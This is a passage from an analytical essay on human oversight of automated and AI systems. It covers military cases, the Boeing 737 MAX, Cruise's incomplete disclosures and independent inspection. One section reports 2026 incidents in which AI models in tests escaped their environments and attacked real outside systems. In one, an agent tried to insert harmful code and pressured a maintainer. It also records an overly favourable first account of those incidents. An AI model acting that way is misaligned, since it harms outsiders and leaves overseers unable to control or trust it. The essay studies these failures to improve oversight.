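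The ship was also in a gun battle with Iranian boats, and the crew expected an air attack. The investigators thought that stress and this expectation had led people to misread the data. The display did not help, because the large screens in front of the captain did not show altitude, and operators had to read it from changing numbers on a small one. Rogers had full authority and approved the shot himself, but the information he received was wrong.

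Holding fire was also dangerous. The year before, an Iraqi aircraft had hit the USS *Stark* with two missiles, killing 37 sailors, and the *Stark* had not fired back. If Rogers had counted every life equally and expected a hit to kill 37 people, he would have needed to be at least 89 per cent sure that the aircraft was attacking for shooting to lower the expected number of deaths (290 ÷ 327). A captain has a special duty to the crew and may well act on less, but the figure gives some idea of how much a wrong code and a misread altitude mattered.

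In the incidents involving the Patriot, an American ground-based system that shoots down aircraft and missiles, the machine itself was wrong. In March 2003 one battery's software classified a Tornado jet returning to Kuwait as an anti-radar missile. The crew checked for the signal that identifies friendly aircraft, received none and fired. The British inquiry found that the criteria for recognising such missiles were too broad, and that the crew's training had not prepared them to spot false alarms. Their main communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they had little outside information to check the software's classification against.

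Ten days later a Patriot radar tracked a ballistic missile that wasn't there. According to Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), an officer ordered the launchers made ready. Because the system was in automatic mode, it fired as soon as they were ready, without an order to fire, and the missiles hit the Hornet.

The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in 2005 and reported that its operators had learned to trust the software of a system designed for heavy missile attacks. In the Iraq war, however, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, and the Patriots faced only nine missile attacks. A system that recognised all nine but mistook one friendly flight in 1,000 for a missile would raise 41 false alarms, and more than four-fifths of its alarms would be wrong. A crew that trusts such a system may be relying on accuracy figures from a war with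 far more enemy missiles and far fewer friendly aircraft.

Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet lieutenant colonel, was the duty officer at an early-warning centre near Moscow when the satellite system reported one American missile launch and then four more, with its highest reliability rating. His job was to tell his superiors what the system had detected, and he had no authority to launch anything. Petrov distrusted the warning and told them the system had malfunctioned. Investigators later traced the alarm to sunlight reflecting off high clouds.

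Petrov was not certain, and later put the odds that the alarm was real at about even. But he reasoned that the United States would not start a nuclear war with five missiles, and he knew that the satellite system was new and not fully reliable. Ground radar, which would soon have detected real missiles, showed nothing. By contrast, the crew that shot down the Tornado had no strong independent reason to doubt the alarm, and a second source of evidence would probably have come too late.

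People remember Petrov because he was right. If the missiles had been real, Soviet leaders would have lost several minutes of warning because of the same decision. Much of the story rests on his own account, but it is still good evidence that a person without the final say can prevent a disaster if the decision depends on their report.

### Setting limits in advance

The US Navy built Aegis to defend against Soviet attacks with too many missiles for a crew to handle one by one. Before a deployment, the crew prepares "doctrine statements", which are rules for how the system should treat objects with a given speed, height, direction and identification. In most modes a person still has to approve the shot, but in the most automatic one the system fires at anything that fits the active rules. The captain decides which rules to activate and when, and a key in the ship's combat centre can prevent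 any missiles from firing.

A captain who expects a missile attack could, for example, permit automatic fire for the next 20 minutes at anything within 15 kilometres that approaches the ship below 100 metres at more than 900 kilometres an hour. Automatic fire under these invented limits of place, time and target type would have spared flight 655, because the airliner was flying at about 12,000 feet (3,700 metres) and, according to the ship's own data, climbing.

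Davidovic would count this as a human decision, even though nobody approves the individual shot. That seems right for the captain in the example. An object flying low and fast toward the ship is almost certainly a weapon, that will still be true in 20 minutes, and the captain can cancel the rule at any moment.

A class of targets is harder to justify when its members can stop being lawful targets. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which works to protect people in war, gives the example of a civilian bus that an army borrows to carry soldiers. The bus is a lawful target during the trip, but not after the army returns it. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) therefore proposes restricting autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks, missiles, warships and military radars. A tank is much less likely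 than a bus to have become a civilian object by the time the weapon strikes.

A soldier can be wounded or surrender within seconds, and attacking them is then illegal. The International Committee of the Red Cross finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which an autonomous weapon could target people without a significant risk of breaking the law. It wants states to ban autonomous weapons that target people.

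A commander who sets a rule for attacks in advance is therefore still exercising command if they can predict what the rule will hit and can withdraw it before circumstances change. A commander who sends a weapon over a city for two days to attack "armed men" cannot reliably do either, because some of the men will be police officers, some will surrender, and the radio link may fail. The officer in the Hornet incident accidentally gave up the decision, not realising what the automatic mode would do with the order.

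### Approval, control or command

Some people want a person to judge each attack immediately before it happens. Brian Burridge, a British air chief marshal, argued that under the law of war the person at the end of the chain should make the last assessment. An attack is unlawful if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage, and both can change after the planners have finished. For example, a pilot may see a school bus pull up beside the target. A person who has doubts can also refuse to act, as Petrov in effect did, whereas a machine would simply follow its rules.

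Critics of requiring human approval can point out that a person approved the attacks on Iran Air Flight 655 and the RAF Tornado. These cases show that approval is not enough, but not that it is useless, since there is no record of all the shots that officers decided not to take. The case for individual approval is strongest when there is time to look again and new information to consider, and weak when a missile will arrive in 15 seconds.

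In *The End of the Loop*, DiNapoli (2026), a US Army lawyer, argues that the Department of Defense should stop using the loop vocabulary. One example is the "loyal wingman", an uncrewed aircraft that accompanies a piloted one and carries out tasks the pilot gives it. The pilot is in the loop if the loop includes choosing the task, but at most on the loop if it covers only the flying and shooting. Anders Fogh Rasmussen, a former head of NATO, would call a person who only gave the initial order out of the loop.

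The phrase also sets no standard for how well the person must understand the decision, and it distracts from the earlier choices people made when they designed and tested the weapon. DiNapoli would replace it with meaningful human control over how targets are selected and attacked, which people could establish in various ways at different stages. He thinks the Department already applies such a standard in practice, though in a disjointed way.

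The complaint about where to draw the loop can be answered fairly simply by naming the action, as in "the pilot approves the mission but not each missile". The complaint about quality is more serious. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado was in the loop by any definition, but it had a minute to decide and little information beyond the software's classification. The term "meaningful human control" at least makes it possible to say that this was not good enough. But "meaningful" needs a definition too, or officials could use it as loosely as they have used "in the loop".

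Hepworth and colleagues think the aim should be "meaningful human command" rather than control. In their view, control assumes machines with little autonomy and people who micromanage them, and so gives up much of the military advantage of more capable systems. They model their proposal on mission command, a practice that goes back to the Prussian army. The commander sets out the purpose of an operation, the desired result and the acceptable risk, and subordinates work out how to achieve it. If the plan fails, the commander expects them to use their initiative within those limits.

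Suppose a commander orders a group of drones to keep a bridge usable until dawn without endangering the village beside it. Under close control, an operator would approve each movement and shot. Under mission command, the drones might choose to block a road several kilometres away to keep the fighting clear of the village. They would have to understand the order's purpose and what the commander would object to but never thought to mention.

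Mission command works among people partly because they share training and an understanding of the task, and because a lieutenant who misuses initiative can face a court martial. A machine cannot be held accountable, so the commander bears all the accountability. The commander therefore needs better evidence about a machine than about a lieutenant before relying on its initiative. Hepworth and colleagues recognise part of this problem, rating machines' ability to meet several principles of mission command as "Yes and No", depending on the context and the machine's role.

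The two proposals are more alike than their names suggest. DiNapoli's version of control includes choices made long before an attack, so it doesn't require anyone to micromanage a drone. The proposals differ mainly in how much interpretation they leave to the machine. An Aegis ship applies limits that its captain can read, whereas a machine under mission command would have to infer what its commander wants. Fixed limits are the safer form of delegation until people can verify a system's aims much better than they can now.

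Others think that human approval at machine speed is an illusion. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reported that critics at a hearing in Washington in September warned that AI may propose military targets faster than people can check them. Some senior officials agree about the speed but draw a different conclusion. General Terrence O'Shaughnessy, who then led North American air defence, told the US Senate in 2020 that the armed forces had to move from having humans in the loop to having them on the loop. DiNapoli quotes the Pentagon's AI chief, Craig Martell, as saying in 2024 "I don't think that's possible anymore" about always keeping a person in the loop when a system decides by itself.

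Human approval of a target can involve very little review. In April 2024 the magazine *+972* published interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers about Lavender, a system that marked people in Gaza as suspected militants. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target and adding nothing except a stamp of approval. The Israeli army replied that Lavender was only a database for cross-checking intelligence, and that analysts had to examine each target independently.

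The speed of an attack can have different causes. When a missile is approaching a ship, the enemy sets the pace, and a captain who wants human judgement has to exercise it in advance. When an officer approves the bombing of a house in 20 seconds, the army has set the pace by choosing how many targets to attack each day and how many people to assign to checking them. It could choose fewer targets or more people, at some military disadvantage, so approval at that speed results from a command decision for which somebody can be held responsible.

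### What states have agreed

The main talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 parties that decides by consensus. On 4 September 2026, after three years of work, the convention's group of experts adopted a set of possible elements for an agreement. The text, as quoted in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), covers systems that, without intervention by a human operator, are "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" with loss of life.

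According to a United Nations transcript, the chair explained that a weapon can fall outside the definition if its users have themselves picked out the group of targets in advance, such as a particular enemy formation. Choosing only a class of targets and letting the system decide which objects to attack does not take the weapon outside the definition. An Aegis ship in its most automatic mode would probably be covered, since it can shoot down crewed aircraft. The text calls for human judgement and control over such systems but does not ban them.

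States disagree about what human control involves. Turkey stated that the text did not require constant, direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use. Russia told a later meeting, recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, that human control was important but that each state should decide its form. Austria, which wants a treaty, complained that a few delegations had made major changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs were missing. In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch judged the result incomplete but sufficient to start negotiations.

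Those negotiations have not started. Halfway through the treaty's review conference in November, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of a binding instrument (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). Under the consensus rule, a single state can block a proposal that all 98 support. The conference ended without a mandate to negotiate, and the parties will continue discussions until 2028. Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, attributes the outcome to Russia, while Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes it to Russia and the United States.

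Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons could negotiate it elsewhere, as states did for the treaties banning anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. The United States, Russia and China joined neither treaty. An autonomous weapons treaty without them might still create a standard that other countries could point to, but it would not bind some of the armed forces most able to build such weapons.

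States have gone further on nuclear weapons, where waiting for a human decision is easier to justify because a mistake could kill millions. Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons when they met in Lima on 16 November 2024. Their affirmation was a political statement, with no means of checking whether either side complied.

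The wording also leaves out people like Petrov, who tell leaders whether an attack is under way but do not decide whether to use nuclear weapons. A state could replace its early-warning officers with software, leave the launch decision to its president, and still comply with the statement. A broader American policy from October 2024, which DiNapoli quotes, barred agencies from using AI to remove a human in the loop from actions critical to "informing and executing" the president's decisions to start or end the use of nuclear weapons. Britain, France and the United States had made a similar joint commitment in 2022.

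### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the Department of Defense, which the administration also calls the Department of War, was about who may set limits on military AI. In January Hegseth ordered the Department to put a clause permitting "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. Anthropic, whose models the Department was already using on classified networks, insisted on two exceptions: mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons.

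In a public statement on 26 February, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that the Department, not private companies, makes military decisions, and that fully autonomous weapons might one day prove critical to national defence. But he said that today's most advanced AI systems were not reliable enough to power such weapons. He added that the Department had not accepted the company's offer to work with it on improving the systems' reliability.

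The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, wrote the same day that the Department had no interest in using AI for weapons that operate without human involvement, or for mass surveillance of Americans, which he said was illegal. He said the Department wanted to use the models for all lawful purposes and would not let any company dictate how it made operational decisions. On 27 February, after Anthropic refused, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its technology, and Hegseth announced that the Department would designate the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic sued in March. A federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures later that month, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a separate designation.

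Neither side publicly argued for weapons without any human involvement, though "human involvement" could mean anything from approving each shot to activating a weapon two days earlier. The Department had a good argument about legitimacy. Its leaders, unlike a company's executives, answer to an elected president and to Congress. If a supplier could refuse a task in the middle of an operation, it would hold some of the real authority over it, which is close to the danger Wei and Shu describe.

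A limit that both sides know before signing is different from a veto during a battle. An aircraft manufacturer that sets a maximum speed for its planes does not take command of the air force that flies them. Anthropic's restriction on weapons was mostly a similar claim about what its product could safely do, and the Department remained free to buy from someone else. The ban on mass surveillance is harder to defend in this way because it concerns what a government should do rather than whether the model works.

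OpenAI reached an agreement with the Department on the day Anthropic's talks collapsed. The terms OpenAI published allow the Department to use its models for all lawful purposes, but not to independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Department policy requires human control. The main such policy, Directive 3000.09, doesn't require a person to approve each attack, and the Department can revise it, so the clause gives much less protection than a fixed ban would.

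## What failures do to confidence

After a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado in 2003, allied pilots had reason to doubt the software that misidentified the aircraft as a missile, the crew that fired, and the armed forces that sent the crew to war without its main communications equipment. Similarly, if an invoice agent pays a forger €4,800, a company's finance director may lose confidence in the agent, in the accountant who approved the payment, or in the software supplier that promised human approval would prevent such losses.

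After a failure, it matters whether the director stops trusting the agent, the accountant or the supplier, because the remedies differ. The supplier can repair the agent, and the company can give the accountant more time or better information. But if the supplier made a promise it had no grounds for, a software update won't help, and the director needs evidence from somebody else. People often blame the wrong party, such as the nearest operator when the fault is in the design (Elish's "moral crumple zone").

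### How much trust one error should cost

John Lee and Katrina See's *Trust in Automation* (2004) gives the standard account of calibrated trust. It treats trust as an attitude, the expectation that a system will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person could lose something. Reliance is the behavior that follows. Trust is calibrated when it matches what the system can do. A person who trusts a system too much relies on it where it fails, and a person who trusts it too little refuses useful help.

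Lee and See add that people should adjust their trust to the task and the moment. An accountant who trusts the invoice agent equally with monthly chair orders and with changed bank accounts has poorly calibrated trust, even if the level is right on average. They also distinguish between knowing how a system has performed, how it works and what its designers meant it to do. Someone who knows only the performance record has little basis for deciding whether to trust the system when it does something new.

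A single error should usually lower trust without destroying it. Suppose the finance director is 90 per cent sure that the agent gets 1 payment in 1,000 wrong, and thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the rate is 1 in 50. The agent then makes one mistake in its first 100 payments. The chance of this is about 9 per cent at the lower error rate and 27 per cent at the higher one, so the director should now be about 75 per cent sure that the lower rate is correct. The expected error rate roughly doubles, from 0.3 to 0.6 per cent. The agent is still the better choice if the accountant gets 1 payment in 100 wrong.

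### Algorithm aversion

Many people would stop using the agent at that point. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey showed this in five experiments, published as *Algorithm Aversion* in 2015. In one task, participants used information from real business students' applications to predict how well each student had done. A statistical model made the same predictions and was more accurate on average. Before a final round for money, participants chose whether their pay would depend on the model's forecasts or their own.

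Some participants had already seen the model's forecasts and how far off they were. In the first experiment, roughly a quarter of these people chose the model, compared with roughly two-thirds of those who had not seen it perform. Even people who had seen the model outperform them were less likely to choose it. In another task, participants ranked American states by number of airline passengers. Their errors were nearly twice as large as the model's, but seeing the model err still made them less willing to use it.

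A reviewer can lose confidence in an agent only over errors that come to light. Dietvorst and colleagues told their participants the right answers, whereas an accountant may not learn for months that an invoice was forged. The loss of confidence in that study can therefore coexist with automation bias, in which people accept a machine's wrong answers. The same accountant could plausibly trust the agent too much all year and too little the week after discovering the fraud.

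Later work also shows that people do not dislike algorithms in general. Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore found in *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019) that people gave advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm than from a person. Professional forecasters in national security gave the algorithm less weight than lay people did, and were less accurate as a result.

Dietvorst and colleagues found in 2018 that a little control overcomes much of people's aversion to algorithms. Participants predicted school pupils' test scores and were told that a model they could use was off by 17.5 percentile points on average. When they had to accept its forecasts unchanged, 32 per cent chose it, but 76 per cent did when they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 points. In a second experiment, a limit of 2 points worked about as well as a limit of 10, so people seemed to care little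 about how much control they had, as long as they had some.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The engines on the 737 MAX, which entered service in 2017, were larger and further forward than those on earlier 737s. This changed how the aircraft handled when its nose was high. Boeing compensated with software called MCAS, which moved part of the tail to push the nose down. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, although the aircraft had two. If that sensor gave a false reading, MCAS could push the nose down, stop when the pilots corrected it, and start again a few seconds later.

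Boeing left MCAS out of the pilots' manual because it wanted airlines to be able to move their crews from older 737s without simulator training. It also assumed that pilots would recognise an MCAS fault as a known kind of tail malfunction and switch off the electric motor within seconds.

On 29 October 2018 Lion Air flight 610 took off from Jakarta with a faulty sensor. The captain countered the software more than 20 times without knowing that it existed, then handed the controls to the first officer. The aircraft hit the sea about 12 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board. The day before, another crew, with an extra pilot in the cockpit, had faced the same fault on the same aircraft and switched off the motor in time.

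Boeing and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) then reminded pilots of the existing procedure and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing changed the software. On 10 March 2019 a sensor failed on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302. Its crew switched off the motor, but the aircraft was flying too fast for them to turn the tail by hand. They switched the motor back on, MCAS pushed the nose down again, and all 157 people on board died.

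The pilots had formal authority over the aircraft throughout, but their real authority was much smaller because Boeing had decided what they would know about it. Pilots cannot judge how far to trust a function that the manufacturer has not mentioned. Maintenance errors and the crews' own handling also contributed, and Indonesia's investigators criticised both in the Lion Air case.

The FAA could have refused to approve the design. It had delegated much of the checking to Boeing's own employees, and in 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the agency about MCAS.

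The loss of confidence therefore spread from the aircraft to the company and its regulator. Other countries had long relied heavily on the FAA's judgement, but China grounded the MAX two days before the FAA did, and European regulators carried out their own review before letting it fly again. The crashes cost Boeing more than $20 billion, and its chief executive lost his job over them. Airlines went back to flying the repaired aircraft in large numbers, but confidence in Boeing took longer to recover. When a panel blew out of a 737 MAX in flight in January 2024, the FAA capped production and sent more of its own inspectors into the factories.

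### Cruise and the missing part of the story

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran driverless taxis in San Francisco. On the night of 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise taxi, which braked hard but also hit her. The taxi stopped, but its software wrongly classified the collision as a side impact and tried to pull the taxi over, dragging the woman about six metres. She survived with serious injuries. The software did not need human approval to pull over, and the movement ended too soon for anyone at Cruise to prevent it, so no human was in the loop for the part of the accident that the software caused.

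More than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging before the company met regulators the next day, according to Quinn Emanuel, a law firm Cruise hired to investigate. Staff planned to show a video of the accident without describing it. A poor internet connection interrupted the video in some meetings, and nobody mentioned the dragging aloud. Cruise also left it out of its statements to journalists. The lawyers did not find that Cruise intended to deceive regulators, and blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude towards officials.

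On 24 October California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits. It said the cars were unsafe and the company had misrepresented safety information. Cruise soon stopped driverless operations across the country, its chief executive resigned, and it dismissed about a quarter of its staff. In November 2024 it admitted giving a federal agency a false report about the accident. General Motors, which had spent more than $10 billion on Cruise, stopped funding the taxis the following month.

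No one can say exactly how much of this the omission caused. Cruise's cars had already annoyed the city by blocking fire engines, and General Motors gave cost and competition as its reasons for leaving. But its rival Waymo kept its permits and opened its San Francisco service to everyone in June 2024, so officials had not given up on driverless cars. Regulators can't observe every ride, so they depend on what the operator reports. If a company might leave out the worst part of an accident, they also have less reason to trust its reports of uneventful weeks.

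A 2004 experiment by Peter Kim and colleagues had a similar result. Participants watched a job interview with an accountant accused of filing an incorrect tax return. When they later saw evidence of guilt, they trusted an accountant who had apologized more than one who had denied the accusation. The experiment concerned one person and a recorded interview, so it can only suggest how regulators treat companies.

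### The testing incidents of 2026

In the summer of 2026, several AI developers had to decide how much to disclose about their own failures. OpenAI reported on 21 July that some of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. Anthropic then searched its records and published a report. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how Claude models had entered real outside systems during tests. Meta and Google confirmed that their models had done the same, according to CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (August 2026) and *The Indian Express*'s *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (September 2026).

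Anthropic's first account was too favourable to its models. It described the incidents as closer to operational failures and suggested that Claude had attacked real targets because it believed they were part of a simulation. In September, after a longer analysis, Anthropic withdrew that explanation. It concluded that the models' reasoning had been biased towards carrying on, and that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said. It also admitted that its pre-release tests had not indicated misalignment this severe, and published the transcript of the most worrying case so that others could check the analysis.

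Anthropic corrected the record unprompted, which is close to the opposite of what Cruise did. The correction is a reason to give more weight to Anthropic's later statements, but equally a reason to give less to the next account it publishes in a hurry.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that automated monitors flagged some faulty training environments, but human reviewers at the company wrongly dismissed some of those flags, so the environments stayed in use longer. Anthropic suspects that faulty environments may have contributed to the incidents.

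The case at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is more encouraging about human judgement. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 test runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get harmful code into a public software project and pressured its maintainer, who refused. AISI found no evidence of real harm.

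But the maintainer worked on the outside project and was not responsible for overseeing AISI's agents. AISI's general security monitoring detected unusual traffic only afterwards, and staff then shut down the tests within an hour. The institute had no monitoring designed to watch the tests as they ran. The incident is good evidence for letting an informed person refuse a change, but it provides little evidence that the people in charge of an agent will catch it. AISI warned that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

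### Whether public confidence moved

Polls show almost no change in Americans' views on the pace of AI. The figures come from Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026), YouGov (2026), and a September AP-NORC poll (Labow, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026).

| Pollster | Dates in 2026 | Too fast | About right |
|---|---|---|---|
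| Pew | 17–23 February | 63% | 19% |
| YouGov | 29 May–1 June | 65% | 22% |
| AP-NORC | 24–28 September | 64% | About 25% |

The pollsters used different samples and wording, and the AP-NORC poll had a margin of error of 2.9 points, so the polls could have missed a small shift, though probably not a large one.

Answers to other questions suggest that worry did grow. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) describes a poll from 18 to 21 September, and Reuters' *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026) appeared the next day. People who already thought AI was moving too fast could become more worried without changing their answer about its pace.

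That rise is hard to attribute to the incidents. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* linked its survey to a series of public warnings about AI that same week. Some groups had also become more worried before July. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the US are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) found that in June a majority of Americans under 30 were, for the first time, more concerned than excited about AI. Among all adults the share was 52 per cent, the same as in 2023, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* (2026).

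These surveys are mostly about AI in general, so they mix confidence in the systems with confidence in the companies behind them. But Euronews' *AI has failed to win people's trust. Its makers?* (2026) reported in August that people trusted the makers even less than the technology. In the AP-NORC poll, 39 per cent of Americans trusted neither main party to handle AI well. None of these polls measured confidence in the people who supervise AI systems.

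People can use AI more even as they trust it less. In March, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that Americans were using AI more while their views of it worsened. This is consistent with Lee and See's distinction between trust and reliance, since someone whose employer has adopted an AI system may rely on it daily without trusting it.

### Confidence without control

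People tell pollsters they want a human to have the final say over AI. In a YouGov survey in Britain in December 2025, 72 per cent said they would not trust AI to act for them without approval. About eight in ten Americans in the AP-NORC poll thought the government should give high priority to keeping AI under human control. But these answers concern what people want before anything goes wrong, so they don't show whether giving a human the final say would preserve customers' confidence in a company that has just lost their money.

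Mikey Dickerson, the first head of the US Digital Service, argued in Military Times in 2026 that a person whose only job is to approve a machine's actions "creates confidence without control". His example is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine from the 1980s. It often halted with an unexplained error message, and the operator pressed P to proceed. Because the messages rarely meant anything, operators learned to press the key automatically. In one case an operator restarted the machine several times and unknowingly gave the patient repeated overdoses. Six patients received overdoses and three died, while the manufacturer insisted that overdoses were impossible.

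The 2018 experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues strengthen this objection. If people accept a model almost as readily when they can change its forecasts by 2 points as by 10, a company can win their confidence with control that barely affects the outcome. That did no harm in the experiments because the model forecast better than the participants. But a bank that gave customers an "approve" button for payments they couldn't check would win undeserved confidence in much the same way.

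Dickerson's stronger claim, that the illusion of human oversight is worse than no oversight, is true only in some cases. The paid testers in Anthropic's study missed most of the dangerous commands but stopped some, which is better than stopping none. A nominal overseer does net harm when other people become less careful because of it, for example when a hospital dismisses burns as impossible or a company cancels its fraud checks because an accountant signs everything.

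It is less certain whether a nominal overseer also makes the later loss of confidence worse. Dickerson offers no measurements of this. In *Artificial Intelligence*, an essay on military AI, Jatho and Kroll (2022) warned that inflated claims risk disillusionment when the technology fails, which is reasonable but also untested. People lost far more confidence in Boeing and Cruise once they learned what each company had held back, which fits the pattern, but neither company had promised a human overseer who did not exist.

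Suppose AI agents from two suppliers each pay a forger after an accountant approves the payment. One supplier had said that accountants caught 60 per cent of forgeries in tests, and the other had said that "a human approves every payment". The first supplier's customer has suffered the kind of loss the supplier warned about. The second supplier's customer learns that the statement was true but nearly worthless, and has reason to reread the rest of the contract. Clear human authority probably protects confidence, but only when the person has the time, information and power to refuse, and when the supplier has said honestly how often that person fails. Jatho and Kroll recommend testing people and machines as one system before claiming that the system is trustworthy.

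### Letting outsiders look

Customers can't run such tests themselves, and a supplier has a stake in the result. The public seems to see the problem. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found in September that 86 per cent of Americans supported independent safety standards for AI companies. Some of the best evidence on what makes inspection reliable comes from factories in India.

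In 2013, Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan published an experiment with several hundred polluting plants in Gujarat, India. The law required the plants to hire outside auditors. Under the usual system, in which each plant chose and paid its own auditor, the auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants broke the limit on particulate pollution, when 59 per cent actually did. For a random group of plants, the researchers assigned the auditors by lot, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors reported much more truthfully, and the plants they inspected cut their pollution.

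An outside inspector who depends on the company is no better a safeguard than a reviewer with an "approve" button. The FAA's reliance on Boeing's employees had a similar weakness.

Anthropic's arrangement with the evaluator METR meets some of these conditions. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), the company announced that six METR staff had access much like an employee's, and compared them to the examiners regulators station inside banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports. For METR's separate investigation of the testing incidents, Anthropic also agreed to let its employees share confidential information. Such access lets an inspector find things a company would not have thought, or wanted, to report.

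Anthropic chose METR as its inspector and negotiated the terms, which no bank does with its regulator. Anthropic can also require narrow redactions. Redactions in METR's October assessment of AI research at the company kept outside readers from following some of the reasoning, so they had to trust METR's judgement there. This is still better than trusting the company alone, since METR would lose its reputation by covering for a developer.

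Inspectors also make mistakes. An outside partner built the misconfigured tests behind Anthropic's four incidents. AISI, which looks for dangerous behaviour in other people's models, failed to watch its own tests closely enough and has said it intends to have METR review what happened.

Inspection can establish whether the person with the final say has real authority, but it can't replace that person, because an inspector who visits in March won't stop a forged invoice in June. An outside auditor could run the fake-invoice test unannounced and give customers the accountant's catch rate. Customers would then have a reason for confidence that didn't depend on the supplier's word, and a baseline for judging the next failure.

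The consequences of a bad result depend on the inspector's powers. METR can publish its findings, but it has no authority to stop Anthropic from releasing a model. California's Department of Motor Vehicles used its authority to take Cruise's driverless cars off the road immediately.
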